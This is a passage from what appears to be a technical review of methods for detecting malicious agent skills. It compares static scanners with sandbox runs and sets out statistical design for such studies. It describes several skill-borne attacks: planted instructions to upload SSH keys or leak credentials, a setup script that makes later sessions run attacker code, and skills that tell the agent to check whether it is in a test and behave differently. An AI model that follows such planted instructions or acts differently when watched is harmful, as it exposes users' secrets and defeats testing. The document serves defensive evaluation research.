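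The benign skills are popular ones that had passed ClawHub's screening. The researchers did not run them to check their behaviour, so the scanner results, like Chen and colleagues' AUC, mainly measure how well static analysis finds known attacks.

### SkillDetonate: following the data

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a tool that can test a skill without knowing what attack to expect. Its sandbox controls what the agent gets when it opens a file. The skill's own files open normally. A sensitive file, such as an SSH key, contains a unique marker like `#data1` instead of the secret. Other files appear not to exist. If the agent later puts the marker in a command or a web request, SkillDetonate can trace it back to the sensitive file.

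A script could disguise the marker by encrypting it, so SkillDetonate also follows the data through system calls. Once a process has read a marked file, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked, whatever its contents.

SkillDetonate then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. It reports a violation if marked data goes to a server the tester hasn't approved, if the skill causes a write outside permitted folders, or if the skill installs, downloads or runs a program from an untrusted source. Some skills write new instructions for the agent while running, and SkillDetonate passes these to the agent so that it can follow them too.

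Ji and colleagues ran it with OpenCode and a DeepSeek model. On SkillJect, a benchmark of planted attacks, it detected 96.7% of malicious skills, averaged over original and disguised versions, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of benign ones. Without tracking marked data, it still detected 95.8%, but false positives rose to 16.0% because benign skills also read sensitive files and use the network.

SkillDetonate detected 87.6% of 622 real malicious skills in their original form. *MalSkillBench* contains 703 such skills, but Ji and colleagues excluded the 81 whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in a Linux sandbox. They argue that these exclusions make their result a lower bound. That is true only if SkillDetonate would have caught the excluded skills at least as often as the rest, and it would probably miss attacks that can't run in the sandbox. If all 81 count as misses, the detection rate drops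 to about 77.5%.

Cisco's static scanner did better on the same original skills, flagging 98.6%. But after Ji and colleagues disguised the skills without changing their behaviour, Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.1%, while SkillDetonate still caught 83.8%.

The result for the skill that uploads a weekly report depends heavily on the sandbox settings. Under the file rules Ji and colleagues describe, `weekly-report.md` would appear not to exist, so the script would stop at its first line unless the agent had put a sample report in the skill's own folder. If the script got past that line and took its token from a protected file, the verdict would depend on whether the tester had approved the reporting service.

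### A score from 0 to 100

Truong-Le and colleagues summarise the run as a number. Their program groups related observations into patterns, such as downloading a file and then running it. A pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points for low, medium or high severity. The program multiplies the points by a factor for the quality of the evidence:

| Evidence | Factor | Limit on points |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related comment with no basis in the skill's files | 0.45 | At most 25 |
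| Weak supporting sign, not seen in the run | 0.50 | At most 25 |
| Intended action, not carried out, with little support | 0.55 | At most 30 |
| Intended action that appears in the skill's files | 0.70 | |
| Dangerous step in the skill's files that the agent skipped | 0.85 | At least 85 |
| Action seen in the run | 1.00 | |
| Action seen in the run and in several independent records | 1.15 | |

The patterns then combine as follows:

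```
score = min(100, strongest pattern
                 + 0.1 × sum of the other patterns
                 + bonus)
```

The bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on the number of independent groups of evidence. There is no bonus if the run has already shown malicious behaviour directly. A high-risk attack that the agent carried out scores 100, and a total of 35 or more counts as malicious.

Suppose the agent reads the report uploader's files but skips the upload. Assume that the program finds two patterns in the script, sending a file to an outside address (medium severity) and reading a token (low severity). They are worth 70 × 0.70 = 49 points and 40 × 0.70 = 28 points, so the score is 49 + 2.8 = 51.8 before any bonus, and the honest uploader counts as malicious. Now suppose the program can't connect the patterns to the script. The first would be worth 38.5 points, which the limit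 reduces to 30, and the second 22. The score is then 32.2, just below the threshold, although a bonus of 5 would push it over. (The example ignores some extra limits on weak patterns.)

Truong-Le and colleagues didn't test how much their results depend on these factors. Each score comes from a single run with Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model.

Part of the dynamic score comes from what the agent reads rather than from what the skill does. An agent that finds a dangerous instruction in SKILL.md and skips it can produce a score of at least 85 without any harmful action. If a static scanner finds the same instruction, its result will probably agree with that score, but the agreement would not show that the scanner can predict what a skill does.

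The final verdict comes from language models that review all the evidence, not from the score alone. One benign skill, research-lookup, had a dynamic score of 27.5, which is what the formula would give for two weak patterns worth 25 points each. The language models still classified it as malicious, with a score of 92, citing an installation command that downloads and runs a script and code that sends an API key to an online service. Overall, though, runtime evidence made the verdicts more accurate. Adding it to the skills' files raised the number of malicious skills caught from 54 to 63 out of 80, and reduced the number of benign skills wrongly flagged from 21 to 5 out of 60.

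### What happens if the agent refuses

The three procedures treat a refusal differently:

| | MalSkillBench | SkillDetonate | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executing agent | OpenCode, model not named | OpenCode with a DeepSeek model | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Time limit | 360 seconds | 900 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Basis of the verdict | Expected signs or a model's judgement | Fixed rules on data and files | Score and language models |
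| If the agent refuses a harmful instruction | Counts as positive | No violation to report | Counts as evidence of intent |

If an agent reads an instruction to upload the user's SSH keys and refuses, two testers would therefore have evidence that the skill is malicious, while the third would have a clean record. A static score could match the first two results but not the third, even though the skill and the agent's actions were the same in all three.

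### The same kinds of attack with two models

Chen and colleagues built malicious skills and ran them in a sandbox with decoy credentials. The credentials leaked in 1 of 150 runs (0.7%) with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and in 12 of 236 runs (5.1%) with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025.

Chen and colleagues tested Claude on eight types of attack in code before they expanded their collection, and Gemini on all 16 types, so they call the comparison preliminary. However, ten of Gemini's 12 leaks came from the seven types that both models faced, so the additional types explain little of the gap between the models.

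On those seven types, Claude identified the threat in 69.3% of runs and Gemini in 29.6%. Claude often carried out part of the instructions even when it had flagged the danger, but it usually stopped before the secret left the sandbox.

SkillsMetric, the static tool from the same study, gives a skill the same score whichever model runs it. If a skill leaks a secret with Gemini but not with Claude, a single static prediction of whether it leaks must be wrong for one of them. The scores also didn't track leaks well across types of attack. SkillsMetric flagged 89.3% of the skills that hid their code with RSA encryption and 82.8% of those with plainly visible harmful commands. With Gemini, the RSA-encrypted skills never leaked the decoy, while those with visible commands leaked it five times.

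A leaked decoy is also a narrow measure of harm. Some of the skills tried to delete files or mine cryptocurrency, and those attacks could succeed without touching a credential. Both models now have successors, so the leak rates are better evidence that agents differ than of how often a current agent would leak a secret. Newer agents still carry out some attacks. The rules that Bühler and colleagues applied to recent models could raise an alert only after the agent, or a program it had started, had made a forbidden system call.

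### Why a quiet run is weak evidence

A run in which nothing bad happens may have missed the harmful part of the skill. *From Instructions to Exploits* calls a result inconclusive if the agent refuses, doesn't activate the skill or never reaches the suspicious code, or if the run times out or the monitoring is incomplete.

Agents often use very little of a skill. The honest citation skill that Bühler and colleagues tested has 14 files, but the agent used only one in each of the first two runs and two in the third. If any of the other 12 had been a harmful script, none of the three runs would have exposed it.

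Repeating the test helps if the harm occurs at random. If a skill misbehaves in one run out of five, three independent runs will all miss it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and ten runs about 11% of the time. Tian and colleagues collected 1,705 successful attacks through skills, using 18 models, and 724 of them (42.5%) had not succeeded in the first round. The later rounds used information from earlier failures, such as an incorrect file path, so repeating the same test might have revealed fewer of these attacks.

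Repeated runs don't help if the test never meets the conditions that trigger the attack. For most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Others needed an account that the sandbox lacked or a server that was no longer online. A skill can also check for signs of a sandbox and avoid harmful actions if it finds them. Ji and colleagues point out that its author can do this without writing code, by instructing the agent to work out whether it is in a test. They suggest varying the prompts, making the sandbox more realistic and developing an agent that follows every branch of a skill's instructions, but accept that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal everything.

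Some attacks are designed to take effect later. *MalSkillBench* describes a real skill, project-init, whose setup script changes Claude Code's settings so that each new session downloads and runs the attacker's code, even if the user never uses the skill again. A sandbox test that ends with the first session would record only the change to the settings file.

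## How to design a study that tests the prediction

Scanners disagree with each other, and so do sandbox tests. A study comparing the two can therefore reach very different answers depending on its researchers' choices. To get a trustworthy answer, they need to make those choices before seeing any results, select skills without favouring high scanner scores, and hide the scores from whoever judges the sandbox runs. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare a cheap screening test with an expensive or invasive one that establishes the diagnosis, and many of their methods apply here.

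### Deciding what counts

The researchers should first fix every choice that affects the static score, from the scanner's version to its warning threshold. The threshold is the easiest of these to adjust afterwards. To guard against this, Truong-Le and colleagues divided their 700 skills into a development set of 560 and a test set of 140, chose thresholds on the development set, and applied them unchanged to the test set. Choosing the thresholds on the test set would have fitted them to chance features of those 140 skills and made the scanners look better than they are. They also kept skills with identical contents in the same set, so that no tool was tested on a copy of a skill used to tune it.

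The runtime outcome needs an equally firm definition. For example, a skill could count as misbehaving if the agent, or a program it started, does any of three things the task doesn't call for: sending a decoy credential to a server, changing files outside the working folder, or installing something that will run in later sessions. Before anyone runs the skill, the researchers would list the servers and files each task needs. The list for the weekly report uploader would include the company's reporting service, so the honest version would pass and the version with an attacker's address would fail.

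### Choosing the skills

The simplest fair sample is a random draw from everything on the marketplace. Any other choice limits what the results apply to. Pandey and colleagues ran nearly all the skills in their sample, regardless of score, but they deliberately left out the most popular skills and the ones nobody uses, so their findings describe the skills between those extremes.

A random draw can still contain many skills from the same publisher. The 6,309 skills that Pandey and colleagues studied came from 2,392 publishers. The median publisher contributed one skill and the largest contributed 266. One publisher's skills often share code and habits, and if all 266 behave alike, running them tells you little more than running one. A standard formula estimates how many independent skills a sample is worth:

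```
effective number = skills / (1 + (skills per publisher − 1) × similarity)
```

Similarity is 0 if skills from the same publisher are no more alike than skills from different publishers, and 1 if all of a publisher's skills behave the same. If similarity is 0.5, a sample of 200 skills, five from each of 40 publishers, provides only as much information as 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 67, independent skills.

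One solution is to draw publishers at random and pick one skill from each. The result then describes the average publisher. To describe the average skill, the researchers would have to weight each chosen skill by the number of skills its publisher offers, and a publisher with 266 skills could dominate the result. Alternatively, they can keep every skill and calculate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole publishers instead of single skills.

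### Control runs, repeats and several agents

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* provides a good model for control runs, although it measures how useful skills are, not how harmful. NVIDIA's researchers gave an agent the same task in the same workspace with and without the skill, and took the difference in results as the skill's contribution. Any other skills the task needed were available in both runs. The researchers did this with four agent products, which also showed how much the result depended on the agent.

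For a small part of their sample, Pandey and colleagues added control runs without the skill. The agent still used the command line and read environment variables in every control run. For the other skills, they ignored any program or tool that appeared in at least half of all runs. This filters out what the agent does routinely, but its occasional behavior can still be mistaken for an effect of the skill.

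Even with controls, a few runs may not show whether a particular skill caused a behavior. Suppose the agent changes a forbidden file in three of five runs with a skill and in none of five without it. If the skill made no difference, there would still be about an 8% chance that all three incidents occurred in the runs with the skill. Some evidence is clear enough that one run suffices, such as the agent sending a decoy credential to an address that appears only in the skill's files.

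Running each skill three times with each of three agents, with a matching control for every run, takes 18 runs per skill. The researchers should decide in advance how to combine the results. Counting a skill as misbehaving if any run goes wrong will catch rare behaviour, but it also makes the skill more likely to be blamed for an unreliable agent's mistakes. A fairer measure is the share of runs with the skill that go wrong minus the share of control runs that go wrong, which also shows degrees of misbehaviour. The researchers should also report each agent separately, because the static score may predict one agent's behaviour much better than another's.

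### Keeping the score out of the outcome

People who know a skill has a high score may look harder for problems in its record. Medical studies avoid this by blinding. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) describe a prostate cancer study in which each man had a blood test and two kinds of scan. The staff who carried out each test didn't know the results of the others.

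A judge who can read the skill can contaminate the runtime outcome even if the static score is hidden. A scanner may flag the sentence "upload the user's SSH keys", and a judge who reads the same sentence may call the run harmful even though the agent never uploaded anything. The score and the verdict then agree because both are based on the same text. Static findings can also contaminate the outcome when they guide the choice of tasks, as they do in *Runtime Skill Audit*.

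Counting blocked instructions as behaviour has the same effect. Truong-Le and colleagues' runtime score can be 85 or more for an instruction that the agent skipped. This suits their aim of finding malicious skills, but not a test of whether a static score predicts the agent's actions.

Counting refusals as harm can greatly inflate the correlation between a scanner's flags and harmful behavior. Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 skills for containing a dangerous instruction, and agents do something harmful with 5 of the flagged skills and 45 of the 900 unflagged ones, which is 5% of each group. The correlation between flag and harm is zero. If the judge also counts 60 flagged skills whose instructions the agent refused, the total for flagged skills rises from 5 to 65 and the correlation rises to 0.58, although the agents' actions haven't changed.

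To prevent this, researchers can give the judge only the task, the list of permitted servers and files, and a record of the agent's actions. They should remove any skill text from that record, because agents' logs often quote it at length. They should also record refusals in a separate column. An attempt that the sandbox stopped should still count as behaviour, because the agent did not refuse and would probably have succeeded on a user's computer. As a check, the researchers can recalculate the results with refusals included. If the agreement rises sharply, much of it comes from the skill's text.

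### Why running only the flagged skills misleads

Running only the skills that a scanner flags, as Liu and colleagues did in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, saves time but doesn't let researchers measure the scanner's recall. Suppose a scanner flags 500 of a marketplace's 10,000 skills, and 50 of those 500 misbehave when researchers run them. The scanner's precision is 10%, but the researchers can't calculate its recall because they don't know how many of the other 9,500 skills would misbehave.

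So they pick 950 of the unflagged skills at random and run those too. Five misbehave.

| | Misbehaved | Did not misbehave | Not run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 450 | 0 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 945 | 8,550 | 9,500 |

The researchers ran every skill the scanner flagged but only a tenth of the unflagged ones, so each unflagged skill they ran represents ten on the marketplace. Of the skills they ran, 50 flagged and five unflagged ones misbehaved. Those five represent about 50 on the marketplace, so the scanner flagged 50 of about 100 misbehaving skills, a recall of about 50%. Counting only the skills they ran would overstate recall at 91% (50 of 55).

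This error, called verification bias, also makes the false-positive rate look too high. Among the skills the researchers ran, 1,395 did not misbehave, and the scanner had flagged 450 of those, or 32%. Across the whole marketplace, the rate is 450 of about 9,900, or 4.5%. Precision is 10% either way because it depends only on the flagged skills, and the researchers ran all of those.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for medical tests in 1983. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, derives it from Bayes' rule, and for this example it comes to:

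```
recall = 50 / (50 + 5/950 × 9,500) = 50 / 100 = 50%
```

If the researchers had run only some of the flagged skills, they would scale up those results in the same way.

The correction can greatly change a study's conclusion. Alonzo describes a study of a heart scan in 487 emergency patients, only 78 of whom had the more invasive test that shows whether they have coronary artery disease. Doctors had sent 62.5% of patients with a positive scan for that test, but only 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the 78, the scan seemed to detect 74.1% of cases, but the corrected estimate was 24.0%.

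The correction assumes that the unflagged skills in the sample are typical of the rest, which is reasonable if they are drawn at random. If researchers instead picked unflagged skills that users had complained about, they would probably find more misbehaviour and underestimate recall. The prostate study had this weakness. None of the tests found anything in 221 of the men, and only one of them had a biopsy. He had it because a computer had detected something in his scan, so he can't represent the other 220. Day and colleagues recommend giving the definitive test to a random share of people with negative results.

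Replacing the run with an easier check for the unflagged skills causes another problem, because the two groups are then judged by different definitions. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes a test for broken elbows in which patients with a positive result were due an X-ray and those with a negative result a phone call about a week later. A phone call can miss a small fracture that an X-ray would show, so "broken elbow" meant something different in each group. Running the flagged skills and having someone read the unflagged ones would mix definitions in much the same way.

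### The affordable design and its uncertainty

In a two-phase design, researchers scan every skill, then run all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. Holtman, Berger and colleagues recommend this design in *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* when the screening test takes few resources and the definitive test takes many, as is the case here. At 18 runs per skill, the example needs 26,100 runs instead of the 180,000 it would take to run every skill. Even if every run took six minutes, 100 sandboxes in parallel would finish in about 26 hours.

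The 50% recall estimate is very uncertain because half of the estimated 100 misbehaving skills are extrapolated from only five observed cases. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed skills on the marketplace runs from about 16 to 116, so recall could be from about 30% to 75%. Doubling the sample to 1,900 unflagged skills and finding ten that misbehave would narrow that range to about 35% to 68%.

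Smaller counts are even less reliable. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients in which corrected recall is 77% if two sampled patients with negative results have the disease, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people, with about 10% receiving the definitive test. The corrected AUC was right on average, but its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time, so these intervals can understate the uncertainty.

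Even if reviewers find no missed threats in a sample, the full set may contain some. Pandey and colleagues had people read 140 randomly chosen skills with benign verdicts, and the readers found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, this means that less than about 2.1% of the skills with benign verdicts were missed threats. But 5,971 skills had benign verdicts, so the system could have missed up to about 125 threats, compared with the 338 skills it flagged.

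The two-phase sample is only a little better for estimating recall than a simple random sample of the same size. Running 1,450 randomly chosen skills would find about 14 that misbehave. If the scanner had flagged seven of them, the interval for recall would be about 23% to 77%. The two-phase sample helps much more with estimating precision, because it includes all 500 flagged skills, while a random sample would include only about 72. Researchers who care mainly about recall could run a random half of the flagged skills and use the saved runs on unflagged ones.

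Obuchowski and Zhou (2002), in *Prospective studies of diagnostic test accuracy when disease prevalence is low*, also consider stratification, which means dividing the population into groups and sampling some more heavily. The researchers could run a larger share of the unflagged skills that scored just below the warning line, then weight the results to correct for this. Stratifying this way helps if most missed skills have scores near the line. If many have scores near zero, it makes the estimate worse, because each one found would represent more skills that nobody ran.

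Comparing two scanners takes fewer runs because, as Holtman and colleagues point out, you only need to run the cases that at least one test flags. If scanner A flagged 60 of the skills that misbehave and scanner B flagged 40, A's recall is 1.5 times B's, however many misbehaving skills both missed. But the study can't show whether either scanner's recall is high.

Failed runs can make the recall estimate unreliable even when the sampling is careful. Chen and colleagues lost about a tenth of their sandbox runs because of network isolation. Suppose 95 of the 950 unflagged skills in the example had never run properly. Recall is still 50% if none of them would have misbehaved, but it is below 5% if all of them would have, because the scanner would then have missed about 1,000 skills. The second case is unlikely, but the researchers should report both limits, along with how often flagged and unflagged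 skills failed to run.

### Choosing a statistic

Once the researchers have scaled up the sample, they have an estimated table for the whole marketplace:

| | Misbehaved | Did not misbehave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Several statistics can summarise it, and they give very different impressions of the same scanner:

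| Statistic | Question it answers | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What share of misbehaving skills did the scanner flag? | 50% |
| Phi | How strongly do flags and misbehaviour go together? | 0.21 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance? | 0.15 |
| AUC | How often does a misbehaving skill outrank one that behaves? | 0.73, using only the flag |
| Spearman's correlation | Do skills with higher scores behave worse? | Needs the actual scores |
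| Calibration | What share of skills misbehaves at each score? | 10% if flagged, 0.5% if not |

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no measurements. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly:

```
phi = (50 × 9,450 − 450 × 50) / √(500 × 9,500 × 100 × 9,900) = 0.21
```

The flag and the run agree on 9,500 of the 10,000 skills, a raw agreement of 95%. If they were unrelated, they would still agree on 94.1% by chance, because most skills are unflagged and most behave well. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (95 − 94.1) / (100 − 94.1), or 0.15.

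Both values look poor partly because their maximum is below 1. Phi can reach 1 only if the flagged skills are exactly the ones that misbehave. The scanner flagged 500 skills and only 100 misbehaved, so at least 400 flags were false alarms. Even if it had caught all 100, phi would be only 0.44. The maximum falls as the gap between the flag rate and the misbehaviour rate grows, so phi can be low when misbehaviour is rare even if the scanner catches every case. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills on ClawHub. If 1% of those skills misbehaved, its phi could not exceed about 0.10, even with perfect recall.

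Phi also changes with the base rate. If the scanner in the example kept its 50% recall and 4.5% false-positive rate on a test collection where half the skills misbehave, its phi would rise from 0.21 to 0.51. A phi from such a collection therefore isn't comparable with one from a marketplace.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the full score instead of a yes-or-no flag. The researchers rank the skills once by static score and once by how badly they behaved, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings. If five skills rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the score and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on behaviour, the correlation is 0.8. This works well if the runtime outcome, such as the share of runs that go wrong, has many levels.

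Rank correlation works badly when nearly every skill has the same outcome. For example, if 1% of skills misbehave and every skill has a different static score, even a score that ranks every misbehaving skill above all the others has a Spearman correlation of only 0.17 with a yes-or-no outcome. Under the same conditions, a correlation of 0.10 corresponds to an AUC of 0.79, which is fairly good. A weak rank correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many skills misbehaved.

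AUC doesn't have this ceiling or depend on the base rate, which makes it the best single measure of ranking when misbehaviour is rare. It can also show when a tool has high recall only because it flags most skills. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, the pattern-matching tool YARA flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills, but also 49 of 60 benign ones. On the development set, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. AUC still needs correction in a two-phase study. Alonzo describes a simple method that weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection, so here each unflagged skill would count ten times.

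Calibration matters most to someone deciding about one skill. In the example, a flagged skill is 19 times as likely to misbehave as an unflagged one (10% compared with 0.5%), which is useful even though phi is only 0.21. The researchers could also calculate the share of skills that misbehave in each score band, but this takes many runs because every band needs enough misbehaving skills for a stable estimate.

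### Noisy measurements and sample size

If a skill's result varies from run to run, its correlation with anything else will look weaker than it is. Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

```
observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)
```

Reliability here is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same skills. A fixed-rule scanner has a reliability of 1 because it always gives the same files the same score. Scanners that use language models are less consistent. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 skills, 84% kept the same verdict, and most of the others were already close to a warning threshold.

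If the score has a reliability of 0.9 and a single sandbox run has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.2. Averaging three runs per skill would raise the reliability of the outcome to 0.75, and the correlation would appear as about 0.25. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. Contamination breaks that assumption, because text that misleads both the scanner and the judge inflates the observed correlation.

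A formula based on the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher gives the number of skills needed to detect a correlation r:

```
n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.842) / (½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))))²
```

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a correlation of that size if it exists.

| Correlation to detect | Skills needed |
|---|---|
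| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.2 | about 194 |
| 0.1 | about 783 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of skills needed to detect it. In the example above, noise reduces the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2, so the researchers need about 194 skills instead of 85. Running each skill three times would lower that to about 127 skills but raise the number of runs from 194 to 381. If the only aim is to detect a correlation, running more skills once each takes fewer runs than running fewer skills repeatedly. But the researchers still need to repeat runs for at least some skills to estimate how much the noise has weakened the result.

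These numbers assume independent skills from a simple random sample and an outcome with many levels. Skills that share a publisher each add less information, so a study would need more of them. For a rare yes-or-no outcome, the number of misbehaving skills matters more than the total, and a random sample of 783 skills would contain only about eight if 1% misbehave. Holtman and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where inflammatory bowel disease affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor about long-lasting stomach or bowel symptoms. To estimate a recall of 80% to within ten percentage points, a conventional study would need 6,146 of these children, of whom 61 would have the disease.

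## What happened when skills were run regardless of their score

Between 28 July and 25 August 2026, Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills (3,947 from the marketplace skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub) and then ran all but three of them, regardless of what the scan found. Earlier researchers had mostly run only the skills that a scanner flagged, so they could not tell how often the others misbehave. Because this study has results for both groups, it is the best available test of whether static analysis of a skill predicts how it behaves when an agent runs it.

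### Three roles and two main models

In the static phase, a language model read every file in each skill and gave the skill a score. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 5,791 skills, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the other 518. Four fixed checks looked for secrets written into the code, commands that download an installer and immediately run it, invisible characters, and program files that a reader can't inspect.

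An agent using Haiku 4.5 then ran each skill in a sandbox without open internet access. The sandbox recorded processes, tool calls and network traffic, and a third model judged the record. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged 5,769 skills. Using another company's model makes the two phases less likely to share blind spots. The study has no recorded judge for 535 skills, and Pandey and colleagues don't explain how those skills enter the results. If they count as unflagged, the totals for the run are slightly too low.

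For most skills, Haiku was both the static reader and the executing agent, which could have weakened the link between score and behaviour. If Haiku recognises a malicious instruction when reading the files, it may also do so during the run and refuse to follow the instruction. The skill would then have a high static score and a clean run. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended in refusal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

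Each phase assessed threat and exposure separately. A phase flagged a skill for threat if it gave the skill a threat score of at least 0.5 out of 1, and for exposure if it found even one exposure issue of any severity. Of the 3,863 exposure findings from the static phase, 44% were low-severity or informational.

### The two cross-tables

Pandey and colleagues published the first three rows of this table. The other rows are arithmetic on their counts.

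| | Threat | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both phases | 11 | 978 |
| Flagged by static analysis only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Flagged by the run only | 33 | 708 |
| Flagged by neither | 5,970 | 2,970 |
| Total | 6,306 | 6,309 |
| Joint flags expected by chance | about 2 | about 703 |
| Run flags among statically flagged skills | 3.6% | 37% |
| Run flags among all other skills | 0.55% | 19% |
| Phi | 0.08 | 0.20 |
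| Highest phi possible with these totals | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| AUC, using only the static flag | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The threat column leaves out three skills that had no threat score from one of the phases.

A static threat flag helps somewhat to predict a threat flag in the sandbox. The sandbox run was six to seven times as likely to flag a skill for threat if static analysis had also flagged it. If the two phases were unrelated and the skills independent, the probability of both phases flagging 11 or more of the same skills would be less than one in 10,000. The evidence is much weaker if one publisher accounts for most of the 11.

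The static flag poorly predicts what the run will find. Of the 303 skills that static analysis flagged for threat, 292 had no threat flag when run. Static analysis also missed 33 of the 44 skills that the run flagged, a recall of 25% (95% confidence interval roughly 13% to 40%). Static analysis and the run gave the same result for 94.8% of skills, barely more than the 94.6% expected by chance.

Static analysis had higher recall for exposure than for threat. It flagged 58% of the skills that the run flagged for exposure, but also 36% of those that the run didn't. Phi is also higher for exposure (0.20 compared with 0.08), mostly because exposure flags are more common and the two phases' totals are closer. The AUC, which avoids this distortion, is almost the same for both. It might be higher if it were calculated from the full static scores, but the paper gives only one threshold for each phase.

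Some of the agreement on exposure may come from separating skills that give an agent something to do from skills that don't. The study's exposure scale gave a score of zero to 3,128 skills, which are style guides, reference material and other prose that gives an agent little to do. If about 1,800 of the 2,970 skills that neither phase flagged were of this kind, and almost none of the flagged ones were, the association among the remaining skills would be close to zero. This is an extreme case, since an agent can do something risky while following plain prose, but a cross-table without the inert skills would be a harder test.

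### What the threat flags were for

About a third of the 345 skills with any sign of threat were hacking tools published openly as skills. Such tools can be used to attack a system or, with permission, to test its defences, and Pandey and colleagues regard whether a marketplace should list them as a policy question. Static analysis can reasonably flag these tools, but in an ordinary run the agent may do nothing harmful because nobody has asked it to attack anything.

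These tools could therefore explain some of the 292 flags that the runs didn't match. But even if static analysis flagged 115 hacking tools and the runs flagged none of them, most of the disagreement must have other causes. Without those tools, the runs would have flagged 11 of 188 statically flagged skills, or 5.9% instead of 3.6%. Phi would rise only from 0.08 to 0.11.

The threat flags from the runs are not a reliable standard either. They fall into just three patterns, and Pandey and colleagues already know that two of these produce false positives. Only nine of the 33 skills flagged by the run alone were selected for human review. If all 33 were false alarms, the static phase would have caught every real threat the runs revealed, and its recall would be 100% instead of 25%.

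Clear-cut theft was very rare. The system classified attempted outbound traffic as an attempt to steal data in only three runs with a skill loaded. The lack of open internet access may have stopped other skills before they reached a harmful step.

### Different problems or the same ones?

Pandey and colleagues argue that the phases disagree because each reveals different things. Reading the files shows which outside packages a skill relies on and how broadly its instructions are worded, even if the agent never uses those parts. Running the skill shows where data goes and whether an action affects more than the component that started it.

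They support this with the number of skills on which each phase reported certain patterns:

| Pattern | Static analysis | Run |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted third-party components | 703 | 1 |
| Agent's authority expanding beyond the task | 776 | 182 |
| Compromise spreading beyond its component | 526 | 730 |
| Sensitive data crossing a trust boundary | 809 | 1,066 |

Static analysis reports more of the first two patterns, and the run reports more of the last two. Pandey and colleagues say the direction would not reverse if both phases were detecting the same property with independent errors. They add that the last row compares different things. Of the 809 static reports, 628 concern skills that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, which makes a leak possible, but nobody saw any data move.

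The reversal rules out the explanation that one phase is more sensitive than the other to every pattern, but it doesn't show that the phases detect different things. Two imperfect tests for the same set of problems can each be better at detecting some of them. The table also gives only totals, so the 526 skills in the third row could all be among the 730, or none of them could be, with very different implications for prediction. A separate cross-table for each pattern would show how many skills overlap.

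The way Pandey and colleagues grouped the findings adds to the uncertainty. The static model wrote its own title for each finding, producing 2,458 different titles. An ordered list of keywords then sorted the findings into patterns, and the 13% of static exposure findings that matched no keyword went into a default group. The same list sorted the findings from the run, but a different model had written most of those. If Claude tends to describe a problem as excessive authority and Gemini tends to describe the same problem as a spreading compromise, the counts would reverse even if both phases had found the same problems. The researchers checked 74 of the assignments by hand, but they say the counts establish only the direction of each gap, not its size.

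The difference on third-party components is probably too large to be explained by wording, and it is the one that best fits their account. But part of it may still come from what the judge was checking for. The sandbox recorded package managers or installers running for 1,105 skills, so software was being installed during the runs, yet the judge reported unvetted components for only one skill. It may have had no way to tell whether the packages were trustworthy, or its instructions may have directed it to check for other things.

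### How much could one run reveal?

Alternatively, the runs may have been too brief to uncover most of the problems that static analysis found. Each skill had one session, and Pandey and colleagues treat the capabilities recorded in it as a minimum. Their static analysis found evidence that half the skills could use the command line, but the sandbox recorded this for only 518, or one in twelve. Static analysis found credential access in 13% of skills (about 820), while the sandbox recorded credential reads for 344. It found network access in 31% (about 1,960), while the sandbox recorded outbound requests for 286.

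The command-line figure may be misleading, however. According to the paper, 518 is also the number of skills for which the sandbox recorded reads of environment variables, and the number that Sonnet 4.6 scanned. Pandey and colleagues don't comment on this match, but if they are the same 518 skills, one batch may have had more complete logging than the others. Records of individual programs also show file and text utilities running for 1,819 skills, and an agent would normally start those from the command line. Some activity may therefore be missing from the records, and the runs may have been less shallow than the figure of one in twelve suggests.

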